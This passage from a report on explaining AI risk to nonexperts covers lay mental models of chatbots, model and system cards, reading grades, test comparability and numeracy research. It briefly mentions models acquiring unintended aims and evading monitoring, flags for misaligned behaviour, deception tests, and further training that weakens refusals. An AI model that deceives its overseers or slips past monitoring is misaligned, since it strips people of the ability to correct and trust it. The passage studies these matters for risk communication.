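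Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they can see in the output but often miss those that arise earlier, when developers collect data, design a system or release it. The contrast is plausible, but the percentages understate what people know. Participants had to describe only one thing that could go wrong, so someone who wrote about invented facts may also have known about the misuse of personal data. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which draws attention to the system's answer rather than to the company behind the system.

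The sample was also unusual, since 93 per cent of participants used generative AI. More than half of all comments on its capabilities were entirely positive, including one that called AI "non biased and fact based". The few non-users were more likely to mention problems with data collection, which may be why some of them did not use it.

Participants did better at judging what was at stake. Two scenarios involved the same failure of common sense, one in a trivia quiz and the other in a recipe for a guest with a nut allergy. People foresaw wasted time or false beliefs from the quiz and bodily injury from the recipe, and they named similar risks whether or not they had read what went wrong. One participant, who had used AI for recipes before, would not do so for this guest. A message may therefore need to explain how a wrong answer can come about, but it may not need to explain that a wrong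 answer about an allergy is dangerous.

Whether the earlier failures belong in a message depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to trust a recipe gains little from learning how the developer got its training data, but a legislator drafting a privacy law needs to know. Li and colleagues argue that wider understanding would help the public hold companies to account. That is a good reason to cover these failures in a system card, but a weak reason to include them in a notice under a chat window.

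Public discussion of AI may help explain the pattern. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 items about language models and health from news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, dated December 2022 to December 2024. The coverage was mostly positive. When it mentioned risks, it usually treated them only as problems of information quality, and it seldom explained that language models generate new text, whereas older tools retrieve existing text. TikTok and Reddit gave risks even less attention than professional outlets did. The study did not test whether this coverage shaped beliefs, but people who relied on it would have had little chance to learn about AI's less visible failures.

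### Six misconceptions about language models

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a chatbot in terms close to an expert's mental model. During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Further training on examples and human preferences changes the same weights. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. The product around the model can add instructions, filters, stored notes and tools such as web search, and may carry out actions the model requests.

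Lin's six misconceptions each contain some truth. The last column of the table applies them to the decisions of users and officials.

| Misconception | What is true | What it leaves out | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next token | The product may use tools and take actions | Whether an official takes the risks of AI agents seriously |
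| It produces the average of the internet | It learns patterns from vast amounts of text | Instructions and settings can change the output greatly | How a business tests a model before buying it |
| It just memorises its training data | It sometimes reproduces text word for word | Much of its output is new combinations | Whether a user takes an answer for a quotation from a source |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not change the weights | The product may store conversations separately | What a user is willing to type |
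| Safety training is a removable filter | Many products do have separate filters | The training alters the weights that also hold the model's skills | How far an official relies on a safeguard |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task does not imply beliefs or desires | Whether a user relies on it for a given task |

Misconceptions about memory have the most direct consequences for ordinary users. Someone who thinks a chatbot forgets everything may paste in a colleague's medical history, while someone who thinks it learns from every conversation may correct an error once and assume it won't recur. Developers can help by explaining what the product stores, for how long, and who can see it.

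For officials, "just autocomplete" is the most dangerous belief, because it makes a system that can run code or send emails sound like a harmless writing aid. The belief that safety training is a detachable filter is less clearly wrong than Lin suggests, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further and weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An official who learns that the training is not a filter might wrongly conclude that nobody can remove its effects, so officials should also find out who has access to the weights.

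Lin doesn't measure how many people hold each belief, so the taxonomy can't replace the survey in the third step. Some of the beliefs Lin lists are incomplete rather than false. For example, Lin criticises journal publishers for warning that models may reproduce text from existing sources, arguing that this distracts from more common problems such as uncredited paraphrase. But the warning is accurate. When readers hold a true but partial belief, a developer should add the missing information without telling them they are mistaken.

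Lin also summarises studies of how people picture chatbots. Users confuse generating an answer with searching for one, misunderstand what products store and reuse, and judge accuracy and risk differently when an interface seems more human. In focus groups, informal theories of chatbots affected how people used them. The confusion with search may matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer than most of the six misconceptions, which do not include it.

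### An example: a wrong dose of medicine

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give a child with a fever. In a short influence diagram, the accuracy of the suggested dose depends on the details in the question and how the system produces its answer. The answer affects the parent's confidence, which affects whether the parent checks the dose before giving it. The harm to the child depends on the dose given and how quickly the parent gets help.

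| Link | Expert picture | Likely lay gap |
|---|---|---|
| From the question to the answer | The dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the product | The parent leaves these out and assumes that the chatbot would ask |
| From the system to the answer | It may compose a dose from learned patterns or take one from a web page, and either can be wrong | The parent thinks that it looks the dose up in a reliable reference book |
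| From the answer to the parent's confidence | A precise, fluent answer can still be wrong | The parent takes an exact number as a sign of accuracy |
| From confidence to the dose given | The leaflet or a pharmacist would reveal most errors | The parent knows that chatbots make mistakes but doesn't expect one now |
| From the dose given to harm | Some overdoses cause damage before there are clear symptoms | The parent waits to see whether the child seems ill |

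The user studies Lin cites support the existence of the gap about looking things up. The other gaps are guesses, and a developer would have to interview parents to confirm them.

A rough calculation can help decide which gap a message should address. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 doses the chatbot gives are wrong, one parent in five checks the dose, and a check reveals nine errors in ten. Then 20 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or about 16, wrong doses reach children. If a message persuaded three parents in five to check, the number would fall to about 9. If a message instead persuaded parents to ask fuller questions, and this reduced the chatbot's wrong answers from 20 to 15, the number would fall to about 12. With different figures, the message about fuller questions might be the better one.

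On these figures, the most important gap is between knowing that chatbots make mistakes and checking a particular answer. A warning meant to close it might read, "This dose could be wrong even though it looks exact, so check it against the leaflet or with a pharmacist before giving it." This tells the parent why and how to check, and it is true whether or not the chatbot searched the web. Adding an explanation of how a language model generates text might persuade more parents to check, or it might only make the notice longer. A 2026 experiment on warnings inside AI products tested this kind of addition.

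### When the experts disagree

The mental models approach assumes that an expert model is more accurate than the public's. That is reasonable for radon and mostly reasonable for doses of medicine, but experts on advanced AI disagree about whether and how it could cause a catastrophe. If a developer's staff drew the expert model on their own, readers might learn only the company's opinion from the resulting message.

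Leaving out the disagreement would mislead readers, but including it is also risky. Fischhoff warned in 1995 that people used to confident experts may mistake an admission of uncertainty for evasion, or conclude that one scientist's guess is as good as another's. In his example of climate change, the estimates of the most and least worried scientists overlapped considerably, yet people sometimes interpreted the debate as though "anything goes".

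An influence diagram can show where experts disagree. For harm from misalignment, the chain might be that a model acquires aims its developers did not intend, the model acts on them in real use, monitoring fails to catch it, and people cannot limit the damage. Suppose two experts agree about every link except monitoring. One expects monitoring to miss 1 attempt in 100, and the other expects it to miss 1 in 2. If they multiply the probabilities along the chain, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 50. Readers who see only the two totals may dismiss both experts. The diagram shows them that the difference comes from monitoring, so better tests of monitoring would help resolve it.

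This works less well when experts disagree about which factors belong in the diagram, which can happen even with everyday failures. Four specialists judged each of Li and colleagues' 24 scenarios, and for 3 of them at least two specialists disagreed with the researchers' explanation of what had gone wrong. One specialist also doubted whether any use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as "unanticipated". For catastrophic risks, a developer should therefore include outside critics among its experts and mark which links are disputed. It can issue a notice about medicine doses before those disputes are resolved.

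### Knowing more and acting differently

Even an accurate mental model may not change what people do. *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,700 adults. Information about radon strengthened people's belief that exposure would harm them, but not their belief that they were likely to be exposed. Interactive risk maps raised the perceived likelihood of exposure, along with worry and willingness to test, though the effects depended on the map's design. In the medicine example, a parent could similarly learn that overdoses are dangerous without becoming more suspicious of the chatbot's answer.

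Behaviour can also change without a measurable gain in knowledge. One of the 12 studies in the review of the mental models approach was a randomised trial of a video about sexually transmitted disease, designed with that approach for adolescent girls. The trial compared the video with a book containing the same information and with existing brochures. Girls given the video learned no more than girls given the other materials, but the latter were twice as likely to be diagnosed with such a disease by the six-month follow-up. The video format, rather than the approach, may explain the difference. In another study, a brochure about nuclear power sources in space increased knowledge but changed attitudes no more than the comparison material did.

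Those unchanged attitudes would be a failure only if the brochure was meant to change them. But a disclaimer about medicine doses also has to work as a safeguard, so researchers who test one should count how many people check the dose, as well as how many can explain why they should. If understanding rises but checking doesn't, the developer may do better to show the relevant part of the leaflet beside the answer than to explain the risk again.

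## Document studies: what current cards and reports tell a nonexpert

People easily miss AI failures that do not show in a chatbot's answer, such as misuse by criminals or careless handling of data. Developers could describe these failures in their model cards and system cards. Researchers have sorted hundreds of thousands of these documents, mostly by computer, to find out whether developers do so. Finding out what people conclude from the documents would require a study of readers, because the counts only cover what developers write.

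### Half a million model cards

Companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models on the website Hugging Face. Developers can attach a model card to each model, but the site sets no standard for its contents. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study by Liang and colleagues, examined 32,111 cards from the site. Most models with many downloads had a card, though some cards were far more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that the new cards were moderately correlated with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that a good card may attract users, but it doesn't show that those users understand the risks better.

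Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied a much larger snapshot from July 2024. They searched each card for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out individual risks. (In a sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's results matched those of human readers 90 per cent of the time.) They applied the same method to Liang's cards, which date from October 2022 or earlier, so readers can compare the two sets.

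| | Cards up to October 2022 | Cards up to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risk | 5,546 (17.3%) | 64,116 (13.9%) |
| Cards with any risk information in that section | 4,179 (13.0%) | 9,668 (2.1%) |
| Cards left after removing copied risk sections | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

The share of cards with a risk section fell only slightly between 2022 and 2024, but the share with any information in that section fell from 13 to 2 per cent. In 2024, 52,983 cards had a risk section only because the developer had left the site's template in place, including its request for details. The 2022 figure is a little uncertain because Rao and colleagues give the number of cards with a risk section that year as both 5,546 and 4,546. If the higher number is right, the 2022 share was about 16 per cent and the fall was steeper.

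The number of cards with some risk information more than doubled while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold, so the falling share does not show that careful developers stopped writing about risk. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of older ones and that their developers reuse the original card. Copying is harmless if the adapted model behaves like the original, but further training can weaken a model's safeguards and make the copied risk section inaccurate.

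Counting every card also gives a student's abandoned project the same weight as a model with millions of users. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* by examining only the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. (Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.) All but two had a card, and 75.2 per cent of the models had specific safety content. Only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

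Popular models therefore seem much better documented than the half-million cards suggest, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. Rao and colleagues looked for whole sections, whereas Chae and colleagues relied largely on keywords, so a card could count for mentioning security even if nobody had tested the model's security.

Among the 500, the amount of safety content had almost no relationship with downloads and depended far more on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Alibaba had published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences referred to it. A business choosing a model can't take a large number of downloads as a sign that someone has documented its risks.

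### What developers write when they do write about risk

Many of the risk statements are too vague to act on. Rao and colleagues found entries such as "makes mistakes", "generates confusion" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", which would be true of almost any model. Chae and colleagues found that developers of popular models often warn of harmful content without describing how they tested for it, what went wrong or under what conditions the safeguards fail.

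Other entries are specific but meaningful only to programmers, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens. A few would help anyone, including advice not to rely on a model alone for urgent medical decisions. Rao and colleagues recommend that a risk statement at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur. For example, "makes mistakes" could become "often misreads handwritten prescriptions", so that a pharmacist would know what to check.

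Rao and colleagues also compared the risks described in model cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI.

| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
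| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, which is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. For example, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning Rao and colleagues cite from a model card is "outputs realistic faces", which describes an ability and leaves readers to work out the harm. Li and colleagues found that lay people seldom thought of malicious use either, so most cards would not tell readers about a risk they are likely to overlook.

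The incident figures do not measure how often each harm occurs. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a slow loss of skills at work. Developers also know more about their models' failures than about how other people will use them. Even so, 4 per cent is very low for a type of harm that accounts for more than a fifth of recorded incidents.

### Scoring whether the information exists

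In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to measure how complete developers' documentation is. They began with 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documents for five frontier models, which together used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, so even a reader who knows what to look for may not know where to find it.

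More than 90 per cent of the 100 cards described the model's architecture, the computing power it needed and the measures its developer used to evaluate it. About 65 per cent covered safety testing, often superficially. Roughly 60 per cent named uses the model was unsuitable for.

The researchers then drew up a 100-point scorecard, with 25 points for safety tests and 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. For each item, a program searched the web for public documents on the model, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60 per cent.

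Developers lost the most points on tests for deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (invented facts) and child safety. Each of these items is worth 4 points, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost 148 (74 per cent) on deception, 124 (62 per cent) on hallucinations and 116 (58 per cent) on child safety. Hallucinations are the failure that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

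Mamirov and colleagues used only what a journalist or official could find online. This gives their method an advantage over Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose May 2024 edition relied on information that developers gave to the researchers. However, if the search program missed a page, the developer lost points for information it had published.

A more serious limitation is that the scorecard has an item for safeguards, worth 4 points, but none for the risk that remains after them or for how sure the developer is of its assessment. A company could therefore score 100 per cent without stating its system's remaining risk. The scorecard also doesn't penalize a company for spreading the information over 300 pages that are hard to read.

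### What the newest system cards contain

Frontier developers write far more documentation than most people who publish on Hugging Face. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The post itself takes about 23 minutes to read.

Anthropic opens the card with a summary that gives its overall risk ratings and explains why it has become less certain about one of them. On hacking, it says that these are the most capable models it has released, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on tests such as ExploitBench and Firefox 147. A journalist can learn from this that the capability has grown. But most people will not know these tests, and the comparison does not show who might be attacked, how often, or how much the safeguards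 reduce the danger.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has a table of contents that shows how much space each subject gets.

| Chapter | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|
| Safety overview | 2 |
| Responses to dangerous or sensitive requests | 6 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks | 4 |
| Health | 2 |
| Hallucinations | 1 |
| Alignment | 23 |
| Monitorability | 28 |
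| Preparedness | Begins on page 71 |

Monitorability is how easily people or monitoring programs can detect a model's bad behaviour, for example by reading its written reasoning. Preparedness is OpenAI's term for its work on severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both matter to an official deciding whether OpenAI could control the system. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the single page on hallucinations. The only test listed there covers cases users had flagged, so its result probably differs from the error rate for ordinary questions.

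OpenAI also published the two-page overview on its website. The overview's points are numbered, and they include bad news that a summary written only to reassure would have left out. OpenAI discloses that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other parts of the overview are less useful to an outsider. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Readers would need to know the number of flags, because half as many could mean 10, which might be reassuring, or 10,000, which would not be. They would also need to know the criteria for a flag and whether any of the flagged actions could have hurt someone outside the company.

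Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moved the preparedness assessment near the beginning, after a change log, a safety overview and short sections on training and internal use. Readers who stop early are now more likely to reach the severe risks, but anyone who had learned the layout of the September card has to learn a new one.

Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 contains more concrete evidence about one severe risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored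 more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

A nonexpert can follow most of these numbers but can't tell what they imply. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about system cards and agrees with Anthropic's conclusion on biology, complains that the company does not make clear what result would have crossed its threshold. Without knowing that, readers can see that 15 days is more than 8.4 but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. To estimate the remaining risk from the exercise, they would also need to know roughly how many people might attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them and how much harm a successful attack would do.

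Mamirov and colleagues found that Google's documents for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests and frontier safety. Meta's documents for Llama 4 concentrated on matters such as environmental footprint and fine-tuning, while xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrated on how the model refuses requests and withstands attacks.

Many people will see only the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with scientific and engineering achievements, including solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics, and covers safety in the fourth of five main sections. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the safety section is second to last, just before prices. Both companies put the benefits first. If Brauner and colleagues are right, this order may lower readers' sense of the danger.

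### What a reading grade measures

A summary helps only if people can follow it. Reading-grade formulas estimate how many years of American schooling a text requires. One of the best known, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

OpenAI's paragraph on monitoring in the GPT-6 Astra overview has 85 words, 6 sentences and about 186 syllables. That gives it a reading grade of about 16, the level of someone finishing a university degree. The high grade comes from long words such as "misalignment", "visibility" and "additionally", since the sentences average only 14 words. One paragraph is a tiny sample, but it comes from the shortest and most accessible part of the card.

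A text with a low reading grade can still be hard to understand. "Astra got half as many flags as Sol" has a grade of about 2, which means a seven-year-old should be able to read it, but few adults could explain what it means. The formula rates "flag" and "token" as easier than "hospital" because they have fewer syllables, and it would give the sentence the same score if the words were in random order.

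A developer that edited only to lower the reading grade could also make a text worse. It might split "The test is weak because the model knew it was a test" into two sentences and drop the "because", so readers would no longer be told why the test is weak. The readability formula is useful for finding overloaded sentences, but to learn whether readers understand a sentence, a developer has to ask them what it means.

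### Why two cards can seldom be compared

A model with a lower reported rate of resistance to jailbreaks may be safer than one with a higher rate if it was tested against more difficult attacks. For example, one company might report that its model resisted 98 per cent of jailbreak attempts after testing it with a fixed list of old tricks, while another reports 95 per cent after its testers kept adapting their requests over long conversations.

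Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often public reports leave out the details needed for such comparisons. They built a database of more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, was missing from 93.9 per cent of results, and the limit on the answer's length was missing from 95.6 per cent.

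Readers also can't always tell from a test's name what it measured. In one example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the test. Another developer could report a "MATH" score based on different questions.

Independent results would help, but 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and test had results from only one organisation. Where scores from several organisations could be grouped under the same measure, they differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. Still, a reader who sees a single score cannot tell whether a second organisation would have obtained a similar one.

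Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 combinations of model and test. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, and the developers reported none. The comparison probably understates what developers disclose, because the database draws heavily on leaderboards and standard testing software and may omit settings that a company described in a long PDF. But readers who find the score on a leaderboard would not see those settings either.

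A developer can have good reasons for using different settings for different tests in one document. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect how most people use the model, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what it can do. A reader who weighs the safety scores against the capability scores is therefore comparing the model's quick answers with answers it gave after thinking for as long as it could.

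The tests also change, even within a company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October system card, has sections on a test called MentalHealthBench and on "blocker deception" that the September card for GPT-6 Astra lacked. The September card had one section on jailbreaks from a fixed set and another on jailbreaks that develop over several messages, but the October card has only the second. New tests may well be better, and a company that never changed its tests would soon be measuring outdated problems. But when a test changes, readers can no longer compare new results with old ones to see whether the models are becoming safer. A developer could run both versions for one release so that readers can see how the results relate.

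Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and corrected it two days later. Among other changes, it replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures, which can matter because the two models have different safeguards. It also changed the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort". Anthropic listed the corrections at the front of the card, but anyone who relied on a news story from the first day would not have seen them.

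Reuel and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a website that shows the same results in a detailed mode for researchers and a summary mode for officials and other nonexperts. If the prompt settings are missing, summary mode displays a plain sentence stating that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. Each test has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended audience. The people the researchers interviewed generally liked the website, and one praised the time it saved. The researchers still plan to test its usability systematically, so the evidence so far covers whether people like the website but not whether they understand the results.

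### The case for long technical cards

Developers can reasonably argue that technical cards can be long because most nonexperts do not need to read them. Specialists can read the cards and tell everyone else what matters. If developers cut the technical detail, specialists would have less to check, and companies could more easily hide a weak argument behind simple language.

A reader who lacks the background to challenge Anthropic can still learn from Mowshowitz's posts that one of its judgements is disputed. He agrees with the company's biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 and tentatively with its misalignment rating. But he disputes its judgement that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI already makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

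A long card also serves as a record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong". A routine test result may interest no one when the card is published, but if the system later causes harm, investigators will want to know what the developer measured and when.

The weakness of this defence is that specialists write for their own readers. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new and important and skips results that look as expected, which suits people who follow every release. But a legislator new to frontier AI needs much of what he leaves out, because a danger that has not changed since the last card may still be large. His post on Fable 5.1 also assumes some familiarity with system cards.

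News reports have the opposite problem of too little space. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a one-minute article, reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. These labels describe what the models can do, and OpenAI covers its safeguards in a separate part of the card. Someone who sees only the labels could easily mistake them for the remaining risk and conclude that the company has released a product it considers critically dangerous.

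Some officials also have to use the evidence themselves. All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions from test results, because they have little time to work through the technical details. A long card is not enough for these readers, even if it serves technical specialists well.

Developers could keep the detail in their cards and write the summary for the people who will pass it on, in sentences that a reporter can copy without changing the meaning. For GPT-6.2, one such sentence might be, "Critical describes what the model can do, not the danger that remains with our safeguards in place." The next sentence would have to state how large OpenAI thinks that danger is.

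## Experiments on numbers: percentages, frequencies and denominators

An AI developer may need to give a number to say how much risk remains, and two correct ways of writing that number can leave readers with different impressions. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied this effect for decades, mostly with the risks of diseases and treatments. AI developers can use their findings, but should check that they hold for their own readers.

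### How well adults handle numbers

Researchers usually measure numeracy with a short test. In *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (1997) asked 287 American women how many heads they would expect in 1,000 flips of a fair coin, how many of 1,000 people would win a prize if each had a 1 per cent chance, and what percentage 1 in 1,000 is. Only about a fifth knew that 1 in 1,000 is 0.1 per cent.

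Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) added eight questions about health risks to a three-question numeracy test, making the 11-question test that many later studies use. In *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples*, they found that 16 to 20 per cent of participants got even the easiest questions wrong, such as which of 1, 5 or 10 per cent is the biggest risk.

The most recent international figures on numeracy come from the Survey of Adult Skills by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2024) reports that on average 25 per cent scored at or below Level 1 in numeracy, and only 14 per cent reached the top two levels. In the United States, 34 per cent scored at or below Level 1. Adults at Level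 1 can do simple sums with whole numbers or money but may struggle with tasks with several steps, such as working out a proportion. The survey tests everyday mathematics in general, so its results are only a rough guide to how people handle probabilities. Still, many adults can't compare "0.04 per cent" with "1 in 900", as a developer might expect them to.

### Equal numbers, unequal impressions

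Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, tested whether less numerate people are more easily swayed by how a number is presented. In one experiment, participants judged the work of students whose exam results appeared either as "74 per cent correct" or as "26 per cent incorrect". The less numerate half of the participants showed a larger framing effect, meaning that their judgements differed more between the two descriptions of the same results.

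In another experiment, participants rated how dangerous a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones, was. Some read that 10 per cent of patients like him would commit an act of violence, and others read that 10 of every 100 would. Among the less numerate, those who read the second version rated him as more dangerous than those who read the first, while the more numerate gave similar ratings to both. In a third experiment, participants could win money by drawing a coloured jelly bean from a bowl with 9 in 100 coloured or from one with 1 in 10 coloured. The second bowl gives the better chance, but 33 per cent of the less numerate preferred the first, compared with 5 per cent of the more numerate.

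Highly numerate people still made some errors. Peters and colleagues also asked some participants to rate a bet that offered 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise paid nothing. Others rated the same bet, except that they would lose 5 cents if they didn't win. The second bet is worse, with an average return of $1.71 instead of $1.75, but the more numerate participants found it more attractive. Peters and colleagues suggest that the $9 looked better to these participants when they could compare it with a tiny loss.

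All four experiments had fewer than 200 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Professional training doesn't remove the effect of the format. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient, Mr Jones. When they read that patients like him had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence, 21 per cent refused to discharge him, compared with 41 per cent when they read that 20 of every 100 such patients would commit violence. Frequencies seem to make people picture actual violent patients. A developer that changes percentages into frequencies may therefore raise concern as well as understanding, and needs to measure the two separately.

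### Natural frequencies

A probability becomes harder to interpret when it depends on another one. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. In the best known, 1 per cent of women at a screening have breast cancer, the test is positive for 80 per cent of the women who have it, and it is also positive for 9.6 per cent of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? To answer, one needs Bayes' rule:

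(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8 per cent

Natural frequencies replace these percentages with counts from a single group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of the 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The arithmetic is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is. In the standard version of the problems, students reasoned correctly 16 per cent of the time with probabilities and 46 per cent with natural frequencies.

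Other researchers have confirmed the benefit but found a lower success rate. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined the results of 35 articles. On average, about 4 per cent of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities, and about 24 per cent when they were given as natural frequencies. About three in four readers would still get the answer wrong, so a developer should state the answer as well as the counts behind it.

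The same difficulty comes up when developers describe monitoring. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of an AI agent's harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000,000 actions are harmful, the monitor flags 90 of those, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 then marks a harmful action, although the percentages make it sound as though nearly all of them do. The monitor also misses 10 harmful actions. A journalist who reads that a company's monitor raised 10,000 flags needs these counts to avoid reporting 10,000 harmful actions.

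People often use "natural frequencies" to mean any statement of the form "31 in 1,000", but the results for Bayesian problems, which require combining probabilities, don't carry over to a statement that gives only one. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to see the effects of drugs in one of five formats. Participants who saw percentages understood slightly more than those who saw the number of people affected in every 1,000. A percentage may therefore work just as well for a single rate.

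Frequencies can also mislead when their denominators vary. In Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), people rated a cancer that killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that killed 24.14 of every 100. A risk written as "1 in 12" also tends to seem more alarming than the same risk written as "10 in 120". In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues combined 11 comparisons of the two forms and found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, slightly less than a medium effect. A developer can avoid both problems by using the same denominator, such as 1,000, for every rate in a document.

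### Relative and absolute changes

The broadest evidence on formats comes from *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons. Health professionals and patients understood natural frequencies better than percentages, with an effect size of 0.69. Most of this evidence concerned the results of diagnostic tests, which helps explain why Woloshin and Schwartz reached a different conclusion about drugs.

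The review also compared relative and absolute changes. If a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the relative reduction is 50 per cent and the absolute reduction is 1 percentage point. People understood the two about equally well, but when they saw the relative figure they thought the benefit was larger (an effect size of 0.41) and were more willing to use the treatment (0.66). By the standard that separates informing from persuading, using the relative figure counts as persuasion, because it makes people keener on the treatment without improving their understanding. None of the 35 studies involved policymakers, who are one of the most important audiences for AI disclosures, so the evidence for that audience is indirect.

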